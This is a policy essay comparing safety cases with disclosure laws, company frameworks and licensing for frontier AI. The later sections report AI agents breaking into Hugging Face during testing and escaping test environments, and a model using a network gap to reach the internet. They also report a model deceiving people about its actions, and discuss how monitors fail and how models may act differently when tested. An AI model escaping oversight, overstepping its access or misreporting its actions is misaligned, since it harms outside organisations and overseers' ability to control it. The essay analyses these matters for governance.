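# Safety cases and their alternatives for governing frontier AI

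## What it means to show that a frontier model is safe enough

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. The few companies that train these models must each decide whether the risk is low enough before they start a large training run, let their staff use the model, or release it to the public. A safety case is one way to justify such a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations already use safety cases. The alternatives for frontier AI include fixed rules, licences, thresholds on computing power or dangerous abilities, examination by outsiders, and company policies backed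 by disclosure laws. Under any of these approaches, people still have to decide how safe is safe enough and check whether a model meets that standard.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A 2023 British government definition of frontier AI referred to "today's most advanced models", and the 2024 version dropped the word "today's". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that this edit implies a model can leave the category without changing, because better ones have appeared. A law that defines the frontier by a fixed number will therefore keep covering models long after they have become ordinary.

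California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as the chance that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. Help does not count if it consists of information already public in much the same form.

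Researchers often mean far greater harm. Buhl and colleagues give as examples tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, each more than a hundred times the corresponding Californian threshold. From here on, this report uses the lower, legal threshold. Because that threshold applies only to single incidents, it leaves out harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination or loss of public trust.

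### How much risk is acceptable

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers distinguish a system's inherent risk, before any safeguards, from the residual risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Acceptable risk is the highest level of residual risk at which training, internal use or release may go ahead.

Older industries have written such limits down, and Koessler and colleagues cite two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Some industries do not rely on a number alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum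 and colleagues, 2026) describes two other rules. Under the first, firms must bring risks that are neither intolerable nor negligible "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the second, a European transport rule, a new system may add no risk beyond the existing state of the art.

Such figures are easily distorted when repeated. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, reports the American nuclear limit as a less than 0.1% chance that a reactor raises cancer risks for people living nearby. A footnote in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the regulator's 0.1% for reactor accidents is a share of certain other risks people already face, which is a very different quantity.

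Frontier AI has no agreed figure for acceptable risk. Wasil and colleagues suggest 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. Buhl and colleagues, in a sketch of what a safety case might look like, set the limit at a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Both offer the numbers only as illustrations, and the two cannot really be compared because Wasil and colleagues specify neither a period nor a death toll. Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets such a number must first choose which harms are in scope, then decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make these value judgements.

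In practice, developers have mostly avoided stating a level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers rely on capability thresholds, which use what a model can do as a stand-in for the harm it might cause. Many also argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. If the baseline moves with each release, risk can accumulate. For example, if each release may add 10% to the risk of the one before it, ten releases can all stay within that limit and together multiply the risk by about 2.6.

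### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the state bears it, a developer may release a model unless an authority shows that the model is dangerous. If the developer bears it, the developer must show that the model is safe before releasing it. For frontier models, the evidence is so often inconclusive that who bears the burden can matter more than the exact limit on risk.

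Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. In Buhl and colleagues' account, a system is assumed to be unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. Wasil and colleagues defend this partly by precedent, since high-risk industries with mature safety practices work this way. They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers had seen unexpected erosion on earlier flights that ended well. He argued that a fault nobody fully understands may do harm next time, even if it has done none so far. Another reason to put the burden on developers is that they know more about their models than any regulator does, and can more easily find out what they don't know.

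*Taking control* used the same reasoning to criticize the companies' own policies. It argued that a policy of testing for dangerous abilities and tightening safeguards when they appear reverses the burden of proof, because developers can keep scaling up until the risk is already there. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise proposes shifting from finding failures afterwards to proving safety beforehand, and predicts that developers would then release models in phases.

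One objection to placing a heavy burden of proof on developers is that it may be impossible to meet. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Requiring developers to show that such systems are safe therefore means requiring them to stop until the science improves. *Taking control* openly accepts that result, but anyone who thinks the benefits of new models are large, or the dangers speculative, will not. Another objection is that developers may seem to have met the burden when they have not. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, and so can create a false sense of safety.

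Leaving the burden with the state has its own drawback. If the law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this point in a different context.

Who has to prove something and how convincing the proof must be are separate questions. SB 53's whistleblower provisions specify both. If an employee shows that unlawful retaliation more likely than not contributed to the action against them, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. The law has no equivalent rule for the models themselves, so it doesn't require anyone to show that a model's risk is acceptable.

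### Five questions to ask of any regime

Regimes for governing frontier AI are easier to compare when broken into parts. Most can be broken down with five questions, all of which SB 53 addresses.

1. Whom does the regime cover? It can pick out models, uses of models, or firms. SB 53 combines two of these. It reaches developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and it reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.
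2. What must the developer show? A prescriptive rule names a measure to take, such as a particular test. A goal-setting rule names an outcome and leaves the developer to show how it gets there. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, their own policy on which risks they test for and what they do about them, and then follow it.
3. What counts as evidence? Wasil and colleagues distinguish evidence from a model's outputs, from its internal workings and from the way its developer trained it, and add evidence about the organisation, such as its information security. SB 53 settles for summaries of the developer's own assessments, with a statement of how far outside evaluators took part.
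4. Who decides? It could be the developer's board, a public authority, a court or a private verifier. Under SB 53 the developer decides whether to release.
5. What follows from failure? The possibilities run from a fine or a lawsuit to extra safeguards or a ban on release. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

Most of the candidates settle only one or two of these matters. A compute threshold determines only whom a regime covers, and Koessler and colleagues recommend it purely as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. A licensing requirement mainly determines who decides, since nobody may proceed until an authority has approved the firm or the model. It leaves open what the applicant has to show. A safety case fixes what the developer must show and how evidence has to support it, but not who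 decides. It can go to a regulator with the power to refuse, or to a company's own directors, who may overrule it.

A government could combine a compute threshold to select the models, a safety case for each, and a licence that depends on the result. Buhl and colleagues note that nuclear, petrochemical and rail operators already need an approved safety case before they receive a licence to build or operate. A developer would still need its framework, which is a policy for all of its frontier models. A safety case covers one system, and in it the developer has to explain why following that policy keeps the risk acceptable.

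Some candidates are also alternatives to each other because they do the same job. A regulator can specify the safety tests that every developer must run or let each developer argue that its own tests were enough, but the more it does of one, the less it does of the other. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a spectrum on which different requirements can sit at different points. Similarly, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using a firm's spending on AI research to decide whether it is covered, which is an alternative to a threshold on training compute. A public agency and a private verifier may also compete for the power to decide.

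### Flexibility, capture and evidential strength

The candidates can be compared on three tests. One is flexibility, a regime's ability to keep up as models and safety methods change. This depends on who has to act before a requirement changes and how long that takes. Under SB 53, for example, a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year, but it can only recommend a new one to the legislature. According to Schuett and colleagues, broad principles adapt better than specific rules, which date quickly and encourage box-ticking. But broad principles are also harder and more expensive to enforce, and they give developers less certainty.

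Resistance to capture is a regime's ability to stop regulated firms or other organised interests from steering its rules, or their enforcement, in their favour. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, since a regulator that learns everything it knows from the companies may come to see the problem as they do. Buhl and colleagues doubt that either rules or safety cases have a clear advantage here. Rule-making may be easier to lobby, but reviewing a safety case takes judgement, which leaves more room for favouritism.

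Evidential strength is how well the evidence a regime requires from a developer supports the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. A developer could publish every document that SB 53 requires, all of them truthful, and readers might still not know whether its model was safe enough. Safety cases can also give weak support for their conclusions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. It also objects to cases that rest on tests at the time of release. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument that they are safe.

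### An invented model

An invented example makes the differences concrete. The model below does not exist, and its numbers stand for no real product.

- Its developer trained it with 4×10^25 FLOP.
- The developer has $2 billion in annual revenue from AI.
- With its safeguards switched off, the model completes a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs.
- With the safeguards on, testers make 300 attempts to misuse it, and all 300 fail.

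The training figure is above the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and below California's threshold of 10^26. The runs without safeguards are evidence about inherent risk, and the 300 failed attempts are evidence about residual risk, but neither result is a probability of catastrophe. A simulated network may be easier to break into than a real one, or the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. The value of the 300 failures also depends on statistics and on how skilled and determined the testers were. Neither an authority that had to prove this model dangerous nor a developer that had to prove it safe could probably do so on these facts.

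## The present arrangement: company frameworks and disclosure laws

A real company with results like these would mostly decide for itself whether to release the model. As of late 2026, neither the United States nor Britain legally requires developers to prove that a frontier model is safe enough, or to get approval before releasing it. Large developers write their own safety frameworks. California requires them to publish and follow those frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union goes further, with a code of practice under which developers explain to a public office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

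### How a safety framework works

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies use different names for them, including preparedness framework, responsible scaling policy and frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a complete framework should cover: how the company looks for risks, how much risk it will accept and how it measures that, which safeguards it will use, and who in the company makes and checks the decisions.

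A company's framework works through a set of if-then rules. The company picks something measurable about its models, the level at which it becomes worrying, and the standard that safeguards must meet from that level upwards. If the company can't meet the standard, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can. Each rule should be backed by an account of how the harm would come about, detailed enough to show that a model that satisfies the rule stays within the company's limit on risk.

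In the invented example, the developer's framework could include this rule. Once a model completes the simulated network attack in more than 2 of 10 runs, the company will release it only if fewer than 1 in 100 misuse attempts get past the safeguards. The model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, so the rule applies. All 300 misuse attempts failed, so the company releases the model. The company chose both thresholds itself, and the safety of its decision depends on whether they were right.

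A safety case can be part of a framework. Stelling and colleagues list it as one way for a company to give positive evidence of safety when security measures and filters on a model's use are not enough alone.

### What the disclosure laws add

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the protection of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum for any of them.

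A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public can't obtain those summaries. To protect trade secrets or security, developers may also black out parts of what they publish.

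New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies much of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. It also gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

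New York also has a supervisor, a new body inside the state's Department of Financial Services known as DIGIT, with a narrower job than California's emergency office. DIGIT implements the law and can make rules under it. Large developers must register with it by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks. A similar law in Illinois, also in force from 2027, adds independent audits, according to the same article.

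The maximum penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version cut New York's maximums by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a company counts as a large developer in both New York and California.

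The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. When the Code appeared in the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

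That chapter comes closer to requiring a safety argument than anything in the American laws. A company that signs it must write down in advance measurable criteria for accepting systemic risk, with a safety margin, and may go ahead only if every risk it has identified meets those criteria. By the time a model goes on the market, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it judges the risks acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

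It still falls short of a safety case that a regulator must approve. The company writes the acceptance criteria itself, and it can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. The Office can object afterwards, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies or order them to withdraw a model.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act with its Code |
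|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Framework goes to | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Owed for each new model | Published summary of risk assessments | Published summary of risk assessments | Report on why the risks are acceptable |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
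| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The invented model's training run was too small to fall under the California and New York laws, so its developer would have no obligations under them for that model. In Europe, however, the developer would have to provide a full Model Report, and with $2 billion in revenue it would risk a fine of about $60 million.

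### Federal action without a statute

Congress has passed no equivalent law. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that discourages state regulation of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would face only embarrassment. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next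 Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives' visit as an endorsement of industry self-regulation over government oversight.

The federal government has nevertheless blocked access to frontier models. In June 2026 it placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which shut out foreign users. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) traces the decision to Commerce Department concerns that people could bypass the models' guardrails. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

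The state disclosure laws played no part in this. Export control was a fast, blunt substitute. Technology companies complained that the government had no consistent approach to the most advanced models, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language report *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. A developer can do much less to prepare for an export ban than for a safety standard it has read.

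### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure point out that no one yet knows much about making these models safe. If a legislature wrote today's tests and safeguards into law, companies might have to keep using them after researchers had found better ones. Disclosure lets each company change its methods as the science improves, provided it does so publicly. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company praised the principle of "trust but verify", which the law applies by requiring transparency rather than prescribing technical measures.

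The present arrangement also adds little work for developers. The major ones had frameworks before the law made them publish any, and SB 53 accepts a system card, the long technical document that companies usually issue with a new model, as a report. Smaller companies are exempt from the heavier duties. If the dangers turn out to be exaggerated, society will have lost little by regulating this way.

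Supporters also expect disclosure to produce the knowledge needed to write better rules. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, its competitors find it harder to call the measure impractical. Published frameworks also let outsiders see when a company lowers its standards. Once the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the Attorney General can enforce what was a voluntary promise.

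Supporters also see disclosure as a first step that is politically possible now. California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which included third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced SB 53, which does not require audits and became law. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's lower house, said that it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

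That prediction has some early support. Illinois added audits, and California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026, though these don't require anyone to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that California published recommendations in November for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. It is less clear whether legislators have learned anything from the disclosures themselves. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

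### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Disclosure works only if the disclosed documents contain something an outsider can check. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks on this, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and recorded the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

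Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The field's youth explains some of the gaps much better than others. Stelling and colleagues accept that it may make low scores natural. On risk analysis, even the combined best practices reach only 39%, which fits the view that nobody yet knows how to do it well. On governance, the combined best practices reach 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Governance here includes having an executive in charge of risk, for which the median score was zero, and internal audit, for which seven of the twelve companies scored zero. Banks have had both for a long time, and AI companies could adopt them without any scientific discovery.

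Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds in their frameworks use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies hedge their largest commitments, including any pause in development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

SB 53 may make this worse. It penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company can avoid nearly all legal risk by promising to do what is appropriate instead of something precise. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. New York's demand for detail encourages more precise commitments, and DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to specify what detail is required.

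The percentages, including Anthropic's 34%, show how much an outsider could hold each company to, rather than how safe the company is. For most companies in 2025, that was not much. The graders read documents and did not observe what companies do, so a careful company with a thin framework would score badly. They scored mainly whether a commitment was present, with little regard to its quality, and they admit that the scoring was partly subjective. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by SaferAI researchers, and some of the frameworks have changed since the scoring.

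### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, soon gave up one of its firmest commitments, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

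SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks. It required developers to publish and justify such a change but did not prevent them from making one. This was still an improvement, because Stelling and colleagues had found earlier revisions that weakened companies' commitments without any clear justification. But a rule that a company can legally rewrite for itself is a weak limit on that company, and it is weakest when competition is fierce and a limit would matter most.

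The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its less careful rivals don't, the rivals will keep advancing the frontier without it. I think this argument is hard to dismiss, but it supports a rule that binds every developer at once, and a standard that a company sets for itself can't do that.

 

### Mythos 5.1 and testing by consent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models before release, but only when developers give it access. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to vetted American organisations. AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

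Nobody has confirmed the reason. Minval Politika cites a source who said some British officials suspected a request from the American government. Anthropic declined to comment. At the release it had said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, so the episode doesn't show that developers in general had stopped cooperating.

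Anthropic broke no disclosure law by leaving AISI out. California requires a large developer to state how far third parties took part in its assessments, but the developer could lawfully answer "not at all." The problem is that a government can build one of the best testing bodies in the world and still lose access from one model to the next, for reasons it may never learn. The episode does not show that Mythos 5.1 was dangerous or that nobody outside the company examined it.

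Other European authorities were already in a weaker position. When Anthropic limited access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026, AISI tested it and published its findings. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which relays those interviews, adds that the AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but that the Office would not say whether it had access. The Commission's enforcement powers began four months later.

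### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

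METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic disclosed similar trouble the same month, admitting that its agents had escaped test environments and breached outside organisations.

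The agents did this damage during testing, before any decision about release. Frameworks and disclosure laws focus mostly on that decision. SB 53 does require a framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. But a company can only use its framework to respond to something it has noticed, and in this case the victim went public four days before the developer knew its own agents were responsible.

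It is also doubtful whether California's law requires a developer to report this kind of incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company that injures no one could easily fall outside both definitions. New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline but uses the same definitions, so it could exclude such a break-in too.

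Much of what the public knows about the attack therefore comes from Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's report and an investigation that OpenAI allowed. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the report and allowing the investigation, but a less forthcoming company might have told the public much less without breaking the law.

### Pauses that companies chose

The best evidence for self-set standards is that companies have paused some of their work, and accepted delays, without a law requiring it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in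 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents in which, according to the Associated Press, its agents had probed American government websites. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said it did so because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

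OpenAI gave up a flagship product because of its own test results. No legislature and few regulators could have acted so quickly. The decision is evidence against the view that companies always put revenue before safety.

Most of these pauses, though, came after something had gone wrong outside the company, not at a threshold that a framework had set in advance. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest exception, because the company's tests found the problem before customers had the model. But outsiders can't judge from one cancelled release how reliable the practice is. They would also need to know how often a company saw similar results and released the model anyway, and the published record doesn't let them count those cases.

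The companies also set the conditions for resuming training. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. American law doesn't require the company to persuade anyone else first.

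## Safety cases: the developer argues and a reviewer judges

In a safety case, a developer must argue that its test results show the risk is acceptable, and someone else must judge whether the argument is sound. The American disclosure laws let a developer publish its results without either step. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Buhl and colleagues explain that critics of the older approach thought firms had little reason to examine the safety of the whole system if they only had to follow design rules.

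### From a claim to a decision

The developer begins with a top claim about an outcome, for example that the yearly probability of a model contributing to a catastrophe stays below a certain limit. Buhl and colleagues would not accept "we ran the best available tests" as a top claim, because it describes what the developer did without establishing that the model is safe. They would also reject "the design follows the standard", since the standard may be inadequate.

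The developer then states the setting in which the claim holds. For a frontier model, this includes who can use it, which tools it can reach, which safeguards are on and how long the approval lasts. The Military Aviation Authority, in *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, tells Britain's armed forces to define the setting before anyone starts writing the argument. It also wants the people who will fly and maintain an aircraft to have a say, which makes sense because designers often misjudge how others will use their product.

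Next the developer breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and keeps dividing them until a test result, a record or an expert's judgement can support each one. Engineers often draw the result as a diagram, using standard symbols such as those of Goal Structuring Notation. Wherever evidence supports a claim, the developer has to explain why it is relevant and why there is enough of it, which test reports alone don't do.

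A reviewer who did not write the case then looks for gaps, and the case goes to whoever makes the decision. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The reviewer needs to know that the developer tested the same system it plans to release. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, objects that outsiders currently can't confirm this or check that the test record is complete. Tang compares AI systems with operating systems, whose makers publish a digital fingerprint for each component so that anyone can detect a substitution.

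Finally, the developer revises the case when the facts change. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around a model, and another for additional training that uses over 10% of the computing power spent on pre-training, the first stage of a model's training. For the invented model, 10% would be at most 4×10^24 FLOP. Once the model exceeds these margins, the developer must write a new case. The developer should also reopen the case when someone discovers a flaw in a safeguard, since the flaw can suddenly invalidate one of the smaller claims.

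### A claim tree for the invented model

Suppose the developer of the invented model wants to sell access to it over the internet. The developer would struggle to argue that the model can't help with a cyberattack, because it completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks with its safeguards off. The safety case therefore has to rely on the safeguards. A small version of the case might look like this.

- Top claim: for the next 12 months, selling access to the model with its safeguards on keeps the probability that it contributes to a catastrophic cyberattack below the agreed limit.
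  - The developer has found the realistic ways in which an attacker could use the model to cause harm on that scale. Evidence: none yet. Outside security experts would have to study the question.
  - Attackers will rarely get past the safeguards. Evidence: the 300 failed attempts at misuse.
  - When an attacker does get past them, staff will notice and cut off access before serious harm follows. Evidence: none yet. The developer would have to run drills.
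  - Nobody can obtain a copy of the model without its safeguards. Evidence: none yet. The developer would need an audit of its security against theft.

The developer's one impressive result supports only one of the four smaller claims. That result was enough for a release under the if-then rule in the developer's own framework, because the rule required only that fewer than 1 in 100 misuse attempts succeed. In a safety case, the developer would have to justify that threshold. If attackers made 5,000 attempts in a year, for example, 50 would succeed at a rate of 1 in 100, and the developer would have to explain why that is tolerable.

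A good reviewer would also ask whether the smaller claims together establish the top claim. Here they don't, because all four could be true while the model, working as an agent for an honest customer, breaks into a system nobody asked it to attack. The tree needs another branch on how the model itself behaves, which is the hardest branch to support.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

Buhl and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that a developer can make about a frontier model. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. The developer asks experts what a catastrophe would require, turns their answers into tests, and shows that the model fails them by a clear margin. This is the easiest argument to support today, provided the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full capabilities.

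An inability argument also stops working as models improve. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI can no longer argue that a model at that level is too weak to be dangerous in cyberspace, although an inability argument might still work for other dangers.

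A developer whose model has a dangerous ability can argue instead that its safeguards will work. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, applies this argument to the risk that an AI agent working inside an AI company will smuggle out secret data. A red team builds versions of the agent that deliberately try to steal data in a replica of the workplace. If the safeguards stop these versions, the developer can argue that the same safeguards would stop the real agent. That inference depends on whether the red team's versions are as good at stealing data as the real agent could be, and on how closely the replica matches the real workplace.

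Developers can support a safeguards argument today in narrow settings, but recent experience is discouraging. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, another of its models in training used a gap in the network settings to get limited internet access on 20 September 2026, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

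Several layers of safeguards are better than one, but how much better depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If two monitors each miss 1 dangerous action in 100 and fail independently, together they miss 1 in 10,000. If the same trick fools both, the second monitor adds almost nothing. A developer that multiplies the two miss rates has to show that the monitors fail independently, which is difficult when both are AI models trained on similar data.

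The remaining option is to argue that the model can be trusted not to do harm even though it has the ability and the opportunity. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreed in November 2026 to examine an argument of this kind. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists the argument's four claims: training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer's intentions; strong tests do not bring out such behaviour; the model has not attempted it during internal use; and monitors could detect the reasoning if a model did reason its way towards subversion.

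The claim about detection supports the two about tests and internal use. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace, seeing no attempts would be weak evidence that it had made none. A model may also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

No developer can yet support a trust argument well enough to rely on it alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the company cannot fully rely on alignment (a model's disposition to act as people intend) to prevent harm during research. Evidence about one model also may not apply to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, according to an interview with the company's head of safety systems quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

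### Why supporters prefer an argument to a list of measures

Supporters of safety cases want the party that knows most about a model to explain why it is safe. A regulator that writes a list of required tests has to know which tests matter, and the people best placed to know work for the developers. With a safety case, the regulator can focus on finding weak points in the developer's reasoning. This is still hard, but the regulator doesn't have to invent the safety methods itself.

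Some developers now say publicly that the burden of proof should lie with them. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay of 30 November 2026, said a developer should have to show sufficient safeguards before its models pass each new capability threshold. The company wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind careless ones.

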